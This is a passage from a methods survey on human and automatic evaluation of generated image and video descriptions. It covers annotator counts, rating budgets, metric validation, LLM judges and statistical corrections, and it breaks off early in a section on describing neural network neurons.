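Comparisons within a language are more reliable because each annotator's strictness cancels out. The human scripts beat GPT-4o's by 1.3 stars in Italian and 1.7 in German, far more than a personal preference is likely to produce. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen is much smaller, at 0.2 stars in Italian and 0.4 in German. If individual preferences typically vary by 0.2 points, as in the invented example, one annotator's taste could account for the Italian gap. The error counts also favour GPT-4o in both languages, but they come from the same two annotators.

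### How many annotators are enough

The usual power analysis calculates how many items a study needs and treats annotators as interchangeable. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the 5 per cent significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a gap of 0.2 points, the standard error can be at most 0.071. If annotators' preferences vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a study with two annotators has a standard error of at least 0.14, however many images they rate. It could reliably detect only gaps of 0.4 points or more.

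Judd and colleagues describe the same ceiling in psychology experiments. If the number of stimuli is fixed, power levels off as researchers add participants, and the maximum depends on how much the stimuli vary. The same argument applies when the number of annotators is fixed and researchers add images.

Under the invented variances, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes at least eight annotators. This table shows roughly how many images and ratings larger groups would need, counting one rating for each system:

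| Annotators | Everyone rates the same images | Each annotator rates different images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 650 images, 13,000 ratings | 1,630 images, 3,300 ratings |
| 20 | 210 images, 8,500 ratings | 580 images, 1,200 ratings |
| 40 | 150 images, 12,300 ratings | 440 images, 880 ratings |

In both arrangements, each annotator rates both systems' descriptions of an image. The figures are slightly optimistic because they are calculated as if the researchers already knew the variances.

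Detecting a small difference between systems can take thousands of ratings even when annotators have no biases. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculates that detecting a one-point difference on the 0-to-100 scale of the WMT translation competition would take at least 10,000 judgements from a "perfect annotator", whose ratings contain random noise but no systematic error. Real annotators would also add the middle term of the formula. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because good systems differ less often and in subtler ways.

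### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a study can afford $B$ ratings per system from $K$ annotators, and each description gets $m$ ratings. There are then $B/m$ descriptions, and if the annotators share the work equally, the variance of the system's average is

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_I^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{B}.$$

Only the first term contains $m$, and it is smallest when $m=1$. A second rating makes a description's score more reliable, but rating a new description improves the estimate of the system's average more.

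In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this with translations. Professional translators marked errors under the MQM scheme, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of text segments, most of them single sentences. The data covered 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. For each document, the same three people rated every system's translation.

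Riley and colleagues then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies. They counted a pair of simulated studies as stable if every significant difference in one had the same direction in the other. Results were consistently more stable with one rating for each of $n$ documents than with two ratings for each of $n/2$ documents.

Results were far more stable when the same person rated all systems' translations of a document than when translations were assigned without such a rule. For German, stability roughly doubled. Having each person rate the same number of translations from each system, but of different documents, helped less. That arrangement cancels out the effect of a rater's general strictness, but not of an unusual reaction to a particular document.

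Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable results for German, but concentrating it on a few raters gave more stable results for Chinese. The Chinese raters agreed more closely than the German ones on the overall ranking of systems, but less closely on single documents. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to this pattern of agreement and still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training.

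The simulations probably understate the risk of using few annotators. All the simulated studies drew on the same seven German and six Chinese raters, and those that split the documents equally among raters used all of them. The results show how much a ranking depends on who rates which document, but not how much it would change with 13 new raters. A ranking could also be stable but wrong if the raters share a bias.

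Some researchers have recommended many more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to divide budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings between more items and more ratings per item. They used a simulator based on five sets of human labels, mostly judgements of whether a text is toxic, unsafe or offensive. The simulator produced answers for people and two models. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as the people's, and model B's had random noise mixed in, so A was better by design. The researchers then searched for the smallest budget at which a test could detect the difference.

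They compared the models on several measures. *Accuracy* is how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. *Total variation* compares the full spread of answers, so a model loses points if it always says "toxic" when people are evenly split. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget when 30 per cent of B's answers were noise, followed by the number of ratings per item that worked best:

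| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| Unsafe chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

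Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google's research blog, that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They add that when the goal is to match the majority vote, adding items helps more than adding raters.

The very high numbers in the last column are hard to apply to real evaluations. A budget of 1,000 with 120 ratings per item covers about eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers a single tweet. Eight comments can be enough in the simulator because B has the same share of noise on every item. A real system may describe landscapes well and crowds badly, and eight photographs would be too few to show that. Pandita and colleagues also measured the width of confidence intervals at the same budgets, and by that measure the best number of ratings per item for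 total variation was between one and eight.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for numerical ratings. Their simulations built on a program from Wein, Homan and colleagues' *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (2023) that accounts for variation in both items and responses when it compares two systems. They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference in mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score for an item and the human average. But when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

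Measuring a model's mean absolute error takes many ratings per critique because noise in the human scores doesn't cancel across critiques. Suppose half of all readers would rate a critique 5 and the other half 1, so the true average is 3. A model that predicts 3 will be 2 points away from any single rating. If every critique divides readers like this, the model's average error with one rating per critique stays at 2 however many critiques there are. Averaging 100 ratings per critique reduces it to about 0.16. A system's average rating doesn't have this problem, since the 5s and 1s cancel across critiques.

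The recommendations therefore conflict much less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average scores, while the studies that recommend more ratings per item tried to match the human average or the spread of opinion on each item. When the metric is accuracy, *Forest vs Tree* also favours one or two ratings per item on four of its five sets of labels. The studies also used different material. Professional translators marking errors under detailed guidelines have less room for legitimate disagreement than members of the public judging whether a comment is offensive.

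The simulators behind the larger numbers also generate new responses for every item, as if each annotator had rated only one. Homan and colleagues name this as a limitation. Simulating responses this way makes annotator effects part of the residual, so they shrink with every additional rating, and the simulations can't show what happens when the same two people rate every item.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this simplification by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one. The toxicity labels came in batches of 20 comments, and the same raters labeled every comment in a batch. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers picked raters separately for each comment, but 2,500 when they picked raters for a whole batch at a time. The increase was smaller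 for some other measures, such as mean absolute error, which went from needing 500 ratings to 1,000.

The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few budgets. The next lower budgets they tried were 250 and 1,000, so the real increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. The best number of ratings per comment stayed at 1 for accuracy and rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error.

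The effect can be even larger when everyone rates every item. DICES has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. With 20 per cent noise in the weaker model, detecting a difference in accuracy took 25,000 ratings when the researchers picked raters separately for each conversation. When they kept the same raters for all conversations, even 50,000 ratings were not enough. If everyone rates every item, the only way to include more people is to collect more ratings per item. Some of the benefit of many ratings per item may therefore come from having more people. A study of system averages can include more people with fewer ratings by giving each person different images.

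### Analysing a study with two or three annotators

Many studies have already collected their ratings from two or three people. Analysis cannot determine how other people would have rated the descriptions, but it can show which conclusions depend on those particular raters.

The simplest check is to compute each annotator's results separately. Suppose Ann rates system A 0.3 points above B on average, and Ben rates it 0.1 above. These two gaps have a mean of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1. A 95 per cent confidence interval based on two observations extends 12.7 standard errors each way, so it runs from −1.07 to 1.47. The multiplier would be 4.3 for three annotators and 2.3 for ten. Ann and Ben's shared preference for A isn't strong evidence either. If each annotator were equally likely to prefer A or B, two would agree half the time and three would all agree a quarter of the time. At least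 six annotators would have to agree unanimously to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level.

A *mixed-effects model* uses all the ratings at once and estimates the variances along with the difference between systems. In R, a common statistics program, the model for this design is

`rating ~ system + (system | annotator) + (system | image)`

The bracketed terms account for differences in how strict annotators are and which systems they prefer, and for each image being harder for some systems than for others. Researchers sometimes write only `(1 | annotator)`, which covers strictness but not preferences. Differences in strictness already cancel out when every annotator rates every system, so the shorter version barely changes the misleadingly small standard error. Steen and Markert recommend including both strictness and preferences, and use a version of the model that treats ratings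 as ordered categories rather than numbers.

A mixed-effects model can't estimate the variation between annotators well from only two or three of them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated scores from language models used as raters, and the same mathematics applies to people. With three raters, the estimated variance in strictness was 0.077 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 4.136). With two, the upper limit would be about a thousand times the estimate. The fitting software may also estimate the variance as zero, and it then calculates the standard error as if all annotators had the same preferences. Researchers should therefore report the estimated annotator variances as well as the difference between systems.

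Researchers can instead treat the annotators as fixed and claim only that these two people rated A higher and would probably do so on other images of the same kind. The annotator term then drops out, and in the example with 500 images the standard error of the gap is 0.05 instead of 0.15. Kishore shows that treating the three simulated raters as fixed raised the reliability of their combined scores from 0.93 to 0.98, although the scores were the same. The higher value is legitimate only if the paper makes the narrower claim.

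Researchers can also take an estimate of annotator variance from a larger study that published its individual ratings, or try a range of plausible values. With two annotators and 500 images, a gap of 0.5 points would remain significant unless annotators' preferences typically varied by more than about 0.35 points. A gap of 0.2 points would not be significant if those preferences typically varied by 0.2 points.

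If different annotators rated different items, differences in strictness may distort the comparison. A common correction is to convert each person's ratings to *z-scores* by subtracting their average rating and dividing by their standard deviation. In the simulations by Riley and colleagues, this helped most when the work was badly distributed, for example when different people had rated different systems' translations of the same document. The correction assumes that everyone rated material of about the same quality. If one annotator had rated only system A and another only system B, both systems would get an average of zero. In the audio-description study, the correction would give German and Italian the same average whether or not the descriptions were equally good.

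The best fix is to recruit more annotators, even if each rates only a few images. In the example with two annotators and 500 images, suppose eight more people each rate both systems on 50 new images, for 800 extra ratings. If all ten annotators' gaps count equally, the standard error falls from 0.150 to 0.084. If the original two annotators provided the 800 extra ratings instead, it would fall only to 0.147.

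## Testing automatic scores against human ratings and combining the two

Recruiting ten annotators for every comparison is expensive, while a program can score thousands of descriptions in minutes. The program can replace some annotators only if its scores track the ratings people would give, so researchers test it on descriptions that people have already rated. The result depends on how researchers measure agreement, how noisy the ratings are and which descriptions they use.

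### Correlations, pairs and ties

Many tests of automatic scores compare descriptions in pairs. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the same description gets the higher automatic score and the higher human rating. Kendall's correlation uses the same comparisons, but subtracts the number of pairs that the scores and ratings rank in opposite orders from the number they rank in the same order, then divides the result by a number of pairs.

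Kendall's tau depends on how researchers treat ties. People using a five-point scale often give two captions the same rating, while a similarity score with many decimal places almost never ties. Suppose ten captions form 45 pairs. People rate the two captions equally in 15 pairs, and the score puts 25 of the other 30 pairs in the human order and five in the opposite order. Dividing the difference, 20, by all 45 pairs gives a tau of 0.44, and dividing it by the 30 untied pairs gives 0.67. A common version, tau-b, divides by the geometric mean of 45 and 30 and gives 0.54. Pairwise accuracy is 83 per cent if the tied pairs are left out and 56 per cent if they count as misses.

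Testing on easy pairs also makes a score look better. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, tested 32 automatic scores on machine-written texts that restate one text in the style of another. For factual accuracy, a count of edited characters had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the human ratings of single texts. On pairs, its agreement with people reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, but the test included only pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points.

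System-level correlations are also imprecise because most studies compare few systems. With five systems and an observed correlation of 0.9, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Rating more descriptions from the same five systems makes their averages more precise, but it doesn't show whether the score would rank a sixth system correctly.

### When the two levels disagree

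*CapArena* has enough data to compare item-level and system-level results. Its annotators compared pairs of detailed captions 6,522 times, with ties allowed, and the researchers used these judgements to rank 14 models. They then replaced each human judgement with one based on an automatic score and recomputed the ranking. They treated small differences in a similarity score as ties, setting the threshold so that ties were about as common as in the human judgements.

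The last column of this table converts the reported Kendall correlations into counts of model pairs:

| Method of choosing | Agreement with people on single pairs of captions | Rank correlation across models | Pairs of models in the human order, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 | 36 |
| BLEU | 0.474 | 0.424 | 60 |
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 | 79 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 | 72 |
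| Always the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 | 72 |
| GPT-4o as judge, no reference | 0.628 | 0.930 | 82 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with reference | 0.627 | 0.943 | 84 |
| A second annotator | 0.683 | | |

VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the caption against the answers. It matches human judgments on fewer individual pairs than METEOR does, but it ranks the models better. A consistent bias toward one model's style distorts rankings more than random errors on single captions, which mostly cancel over hundreds of comparisons. METEOR's estimates of each model's win rate were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

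Always choosing the longer caption matches human preferences slightly more often than METEOR does. The annotators were told to ignore length, so they probably preferred longer captions because these contained more correct detail. The rule would stop working as soon as a developer trained a model to pad its captions.

The item-level figures are precise because they are based on thousands of judgements. The system-level figures cover only 14 models, so their confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.44 to 0.93 for METEOR and 0.68 to 0.97 for VDC-Score. VDC-Score's advantage depends on seven pairs of models, and a different set of models might reverse it. GPT-4o's lead over METEOR is more convincing because it appears at both levels.

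### How noisy ratings limit a correlation

No automatic score can correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random error. Let $S$ be the automatic score and $H=T+E$ the human rating, made up as before of a true score and an error, and suppose that the error is also unrelated to $S$. The error then adds to the spread of the ratings but not to their covariance with the score, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(S,H)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,T)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_H}=\operatorname{corr}(S,T)\cdot\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_H}=\operatorname{corr}(S,T)\cdot\sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

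If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.60, even a perfect automatic score can correlate with them at no more than $\sqrt{0.60}$, or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.46 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.59 with the true scores. These calculations assume that the automatic score is free of noise, as BLEU is. If an LLM judge scores the same text differently each time, the maximum correlation is also multiplied by the square root of the judge's reliability.

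The formula also explains how an automatic score can agree with annotators better than the annotators agree with one another. If one annotator's reliability is 0.43, two such annotators' ratings correlate at only 0.43 because both sets are noisy. A perfect automatic score would have no noise, so it would correlate with either annotator's ratings at $\sqrt{0.43}$, or 0.66.

Noise doesn't explain every low correlation, as *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) shows. The study tested chatbots that answer questions about data with a chart and a written explanation. Two experts had rated 120 of these replies from 0 to 100 on several criteria. Palani and Setlur compared the ratings with three similarity scores and with 13 measures of their own that need no reference. One of these measures recalculates the chart's values from the data, and another checks whether the chart applies the filters the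 user asked for.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 |
| The 13 new measures | Median 0.60, range 0.42 to 0.74 |

The experts' agreement across the whole set was 0.76 (weighted kappa). If that is roughly one expert's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.86 for the average of their ratings, and a perfect automatic score could correlate with that average at about 0.93. BLEU's correlation was only 0.18, so noise in the ratings alone does not explain it. However, the comparison favours the new measures because each targets the criterion it is tested on, while BLEU measures shared wording in general.

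With 120 replies, the confidence interval for BERTScore's 0.46 is about 0.31 to 0.59. Palani and Setlur compared their measures with earlier versions that use references and found no significant difference on 11 of the 13. They caution that this doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 400 replies.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability can also mislead. If annotators and an automatic score both favor longer descriptions, their errors are related, and the observed correlation overstates how well the score measures quality. The reliability must be estimated on similar material and for the same kind of ratings used in the test, single or averaged.

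### An audit of caption metrics

Scores trained on human ratings can do well on a test because their training data included the answers. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of rated captions that researchers use to train and test scores such as Polos, DENEB and Pearl. Within each collection, the training and test material barely overlap, but the collections share photographs, captions and ratings with one another.

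Each Polaris test sample is one stored rating of a caption. The audit found 68.4 per cent of these samples in the Spica training set, nearly always with the same rating. Pearl, which is trained on Spica, had a Kendall correlation of 0.613 on the Polaris test, which fell to 0.576 after the researchers removed the duplicates and retrained it.

Training on less data could also lower a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues checked where the loss occurred. The duplicates had raised Pearl's correlation by 0.064 on the duplicated test samples, but by only 0.012 on samples whose images were absent from the training set. When the researchers instead removed an equal amount of similar material and left the duplicates in, Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated samples. The advantage also grew with every pass through the training data, as expected if the model was memorising ratings.

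DENEB gained less than 0.01 from its duplicates. Its training set, Nebula, stores each caption once with an average rating. Pearl was trained on Spica, which stores every rating separately, so each duplicated caption appeared about six times per pass through the training data. Pearl came 12th on the Polaris test without the duplicates but would have come first with them. The papers that introduced these scores avoided this problem by testing each new score on material outside its training data. The problem arises when later papers compare scores across collections.

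The audit also shows that a high correlation on these tests can come from an easy task. About a quarter of the Polaris test samples have the lowest possible rating, mostly because the caption doesn't belong to the image. Zhang and colleagues split Kendall's correlation exactly into two parts:

$$\tau_{\text{all}}=w_1(2A-1)+w_2\,\tau_{\text{above}}.$$

$A$ is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen better-rated caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one, and $\tau_{\text{above}}$ is the correlation among the better-rated captions. The weights depend only on the test set and are about 0.45 and 0.55 for Polaris. The leading scores have an $A$ of about 0.96, which contributes $0.45\times0.92$, or 0.42. A score could therefore reach 0.42 while ordering the better-rated captions at random. The best scores on Polaris get about 70 per cent of their total from ranking the lowest-rated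 captions below the rest.

On all three recent tests, CLIPScore, which compares a caption with the image itself, matches human ratings better than a single-word version of BLEU does over all samples, but worse once the lowest-rated samples are removed. This matters when researchers compare good captioning models, whose captions rarely belong to the wrong image.

To put the remaining correlations in context, Zhang and colleagues treated one person's ratings as an automatic score and correlated them with the average of other people's ratings of the same captions. For captions above the lowest rating, this human correlation is 0.311 on Polaris and 0.302 on Spica. Most automatic scores have significantly lower correlations, but three LLM judges have significantly higher ones on both tests.

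Those judges have not surpassed human judgement, because noise in the ratings lowers the human correlation they are compared with. If one rating has reliability $r$ and the average of the others has reliability $r_k$, the ordinary correlation between them is $\sqrt{r\,r_k}$, while a perfect measure of the average opinion would correlate with one rating at $\sqrt r$. With $r=0.43$ and two other raters, the correlations are 0.51 and 0.66. A score that correlates with one rating at a value between these does better than the average of the other two raters but worse than a perfect measure.

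The recent tests also can't separate scores of similar quality. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images and recalculated the difference between each pair of scores. Only one of the nine differences between Polos, DENEB and Pearl across the three recent tests was significant. A simple linear model, given ready-made numerical representations of the image and texts, matched or beat all three scores.

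### Predicting the rating itself

Correlation ignores the scale, so a score can correlate well with ratings without predicting any of them. Jangra and de Wynter instead learned a conversion from each automatic score to the human scale and tested it on new texts. They then compared the average error with two benchmarks:

$$\Psi=\frac{\text{error of a constant guess}-\text{error of the converted score}}{\text{error of a constant guess}-\text{error of one annotator}}.$$

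The constant guess is the mean rating in the training data, and the annotator's error is how far one annotator's ratings are from the combined ratings of the other two. $\Psi$ is 0 for a score that does no better than the constant guess and 1 for a score that does as well as an annotator. If the constant guess is off by 1.0 points on average, an annotator by 0.4 and the converted score by 0.7, then $\Psi$ is 0.5.

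The dataset covers ten languages, with about 1,000 rewriting tasks in each and three annotators per text. For style, the raw correlation with human ratings averaged 0.07 for LaBSE, an embedding score, and reached 0.39 for the LLM judge Gemma 4. After conversion, LaBSE and a count of copied wording had a $\Psi$ of 0.43, higher than any single LLM judge. LaBSE's average raw correlation was low because the correlation was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese. Converting the scores separately for each language recovered the information lost in averaging.

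Combining all the scores raised $\Psi$ for style to 0.78. For factual accuracy and whether the text borrowed unwanted content, single scores already did well, and combining them added little. All these results require human ratings in each language. The training and test texts also came from the same pool of models, so the conversion might work less well for a new system.

A problem with $\Psi$ is that better annotators make its target harder to reach. For style and usability, $\Psi$ was lower in languages where annotators agreed more. For usability in Japanese, it exceeded 1, largely because one annotator often disagreed with the other two. Comparing an automatic score with a constant guess avoids this problem and can completely change how a result is interpreted.

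Alam and colleagues argue that small trained models can do much of the scoring that LLM judges do. They had GPT-4.1 rate about 560,000 texts and used these ratings to train and select models with fewer than a billion parameters. Unlike many LLM judges, these models always give the same text the same score. On the study's 8,617 human-rated texts, the best small model was off by an average of 0.78 points, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.01 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was also about a hundred times faster than Flash-Lite and cost about a tenth as much.

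But the human ratings of those texts average 4.33 out of 5, so a program that gave every text a 5 would be off by an average of 0.67 points, less than any of the models. It would also beat the best model on headlines, question answering, summaries and translations, and lose only on paraphrases. The small models are fast and repeatable, but an average error of 0.78 on such high ratings doesn't show that they can distinguish good texts from bad ones. They may also have learned GPT-4.1's biases, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge.

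### LLM judges and how to check them

LLM judges are the main automatic alternative to similarity scores. A judge that accepts images can use the picture, apply a written criterion and give credit for correct details that no reference mentions. In the caption audit, the three leading judges on the Polaris and Spica tests were openly available models not trained on caption ratings, and they took the image, caption and references together as input. One caption mentioned two women, but the photograph showed a woman and a man. Its trained and embedding scores were high, but the judge gave it a low score, as people had.

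*From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (Masala and Leordeanu, 2025) also found that, for video descriptions, a panel of such models agreed with human preferences better than text-similarity scores did.

Judges have biases that averaging over many descriptions doesn't remove. They can favour long answers, the text shown first, or text from models similar to themselves. Alam and colleagues cite studies in which judges chose incorrect answers over correct ones, were inconsistent across languages, or preferred A to B and B to C but also C to A. In *CapArena*, GPT-4o judged a contest that included its own captions. Researchers can reverse the order of two texts and ask again, or use a judge from a different company, but they need human ratings to check whether the remaining preferences are right.

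Agreement with human ratings also depends on the type of criterion. In Palani and Setlur's study, measures that checked data values, filters and factual claims against the data had correlations of 0.68 to 0.74 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.52 for measures that used a language model to judge insight or coherence.

Validation samples are often too small to rule out a serious bias. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, asked models to describe short, silent clips of children interacting with other people. An LLM judge split each human reference into single claims and counted how many the model's description covered. The researchers call this share recall. Two experts checked the judge on 31 descriptions by each of two models:

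| Model | Recall according to the judge | Recall according to the experts | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.7% | 7.2 points (−0.4 to 14.6) |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.2% | 49.6% | 2.5 points (−5.7 to 11.0) |

Both intervals include zero, so Huynh and colleagues report no significant bias. But the interval for Qwen3.5-27B also includes a difference of 14 points, which would mean that the judge misses nearly half of what the model gets right. The check on single claims supports this possibility, since the judge missed 46.7 per cent of this model's claims that the experts considered covered and wrongly credited only 3.8 per cent of the others. Huynh and colleagues reasonably treat the judge's recall as a lower bound.

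With those two error rates, a model whose true recall is $q$ would get

$$(1-0.467)\,q+0.038\,(1-q)=0.038+0.495\,q$$

from the judge. A true gap of ten points between two models would then shrink to about five. The order would stay the same if the judge made these errors equally often for both models, but 31 descriptions each can't establish that either. Narrowing the interval for Qwen3.5-27B from about 7.5 points on each side to two would take roughly 440 descriptions.

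Huynh and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the descriptions written by four models. GPT-5's recall scores for single descriptions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the original judge's scores. This is some evidence that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of judge, but both judges can overlook the same correct claims.

### Tests without human ratings

Deliberately damaged texts can also stand in for human ratings. Eigler and colleagues had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. They ranked automatic scores by how well each tracked the damage, then compared that ranking with one based on human ratings. The correlation between the two rankings reached 0.96 on question answering in Czech. On summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model did the damage and how it was prompted. The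 rankings may disagree because real summaries contain different faults from the artificial ones, or because people weigh those faults differently.

Such a test also needs a harmless rewrite for comparison. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested MAUVE, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. With features from the language model GPT-2, paraphrases that kept the meaning moved the score by 27.3 units, almost as much as the 27.6 units from adding contradictions, so the contradiction result alone would have made MAUVE look more sensitive to contradictions than it was.

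### Correcting an automatic score with a few ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between a precise but biased automatic score and a small set of human ratings. Suppose a system has written $N$ descriptions, a program has scored them all, and people have rated a random sample of $n$. If the rated sample happens to have higher automatic scores than the full set, it probably contains better descriptions than usual, so the human average is probably too high. The corrected estimate is

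$$\hat\mu=\bar h_n-\beta\,(\bar s_n-\bar s_N),$$

where $\bar h_n$ is the average human rating, and $\bar s_n$ and $\bar s_N$ are the average automatic scores in the sample and the full set. For example, say that the human average is 3.60, the average automatic score is 0.52 in the sample and 0.50 overall, and ratings rise by 2 points for each unit of the score. The estimate becomes $3.60-2\times0.02=3.56$.

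Statisticians call a score used in this way a *control variate*. The best $\beta$ is the slope that predicts ratings from scores, $r\sigma_h/\sigma_s$, where $r$ is their item-level correlation. The variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left[1-r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right].$$

When there are far more scored descriptions than rated ones, $n/N$ is close to zero and the variance falls by a factor of $1-r^2$:

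| Correlation with the ratings | Share of ratings saved | What 100 ratings are then worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 3% | 103 |
| 0.24 | 6% | 106 |
| 0.46 | 21% | 127 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 156 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 278 |

An automatic score that correlates weakly with human ratings barely reduces the number of ratings needed, because the reduction depends on the squared correlation, $r^2$. Noise in the ratings also limits the reduction, since even a perfect score has an $r^2$ no higher than the ratings' reliability. At a reliability of 0.60, no score can reduce the number of ratings needed by more than 60 per cent.

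*The Price of Debiasing Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested this method on summaries and answers to questions, and found that it lowered the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13 per cent. The paper also proved that no other unbiased estimator could do better in general, so larger savings would need better automatic scores or less noisy ratings.

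LLM judges correlate better with human ratings, and researchers now often correct them with *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. Its basic form suits a judge that uses the same scale as people. It takes the judge's average score over all descriptions and adds the average of the human ratings minus the judge's scores on the rated ones, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 1. If the judge's scores and the human ratings have the same spread, the variance is multiplied by $2(1-r)$. At $r=0.8$ this is 0.40, close to the best possible 0.36. At $r=0.46$ it is 1.08, slightly worse than using the human ratings alone. Later versions avoid this by estimating $\beta$ from the data.

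Huynh and colleagues did not combine the judge's scores with the expert ratings, but their figures show what the basic form could do for a small study. Over all the public clips, about 1,050, the judge gave Qwen3.5-27B a recall of 21.9 per cent. Adding the 7.2-point difference gives 29.1. For GPT-5 mini, the same calculation gives $43.8+2.5=46.3$. The intervals for the differences are narrower than those for the experts' averages, so combining the scores makes the 31 expert-rated descriptions about as precise as 40 rated by experts alone for Qwen3.5-27B, and 65 for GPT-5 mini. These estimates assume that the 31 descriptions are a random sample of the public ones.

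*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) showed that if an automatic judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction to the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### When the correction fails

The method requires human ratings for a random sample of the images. If annotators rate only the first 100 images, and those are mostly simple portraits, the difference between their ratings and the judge's scores may not hold for crowds or street scenes. Researchers can oversample difficult images, but they then have to weight each rating to correct for this.

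A correction for one system may also be wrong for another. If a judge underrates short descriptions, a system that writes briefly needs a larger upward correction, so each system needs its own human ratings. The relevant $r$ is also the correlation among that system's descriptions, which can be much lower than the correlation across a mixture of good and bad systems. For comparing two systems on the same images, the relevant correlation is between the gaps in their human ratings and the gaps in their automatic scores. *CapArena*'s 0.943 is a correlation across models and does not measure either of these correlations.

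With few ratings, $\beta$ is itself uncertain, and the formula understates the variance. This risk is greater if researchers try 30 automatic scores and keep the one that correlates best with the same 50 ratings, so they should choose the score on separate data. They should also train the score on separate data. If it were trained on the rated descriptions, its errors would be smaller on those than on the unrated ones, and the correction would be too small.

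The corrected average also keeps any bias that the annotators share, and the method doesn't reduce the variance that comes from having few annotators. In the earlier example with two annotators and 500 images, the standard error of the gap between the systems was 0.150. Even an automatic score that removed all the variation between images and all the residual noise would lower it only to 0.141.

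## Descriptions of what a network's neurons respond to

A *neuron* in a neural network computes one number, its *activation*, for every input. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and others to a mixture. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows one neuron that responds to grass near animals and another that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Because of such mixtures, researchers who study language models often describe *features* instead. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, which ideally has a single meaning.

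Annotators can see all of a photograph they describe, but they see only a few of the possible inputs to a neuron, usually the ones that activate it most. If those examples all show dogs on grass, then "dogs", "grass" and "dogs on grass" all fit, and the neuron may also respond weakly to cats. A person can therefore describe the examples accurately and still be wrong about the neuron. However, researchers can test a neuron description in a way they can't test a description of a photograph, by giving the network a new input and measuring whether the neuron activates.

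### MILAN and the missing baseline

Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN, a program that describes neurons in image networks. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, they took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was active. Three crowd workers each wrote a sentence about what the highlighted regions showed. MILAN learned from these sentences. Given a neuron's regions $E$, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

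$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),$$

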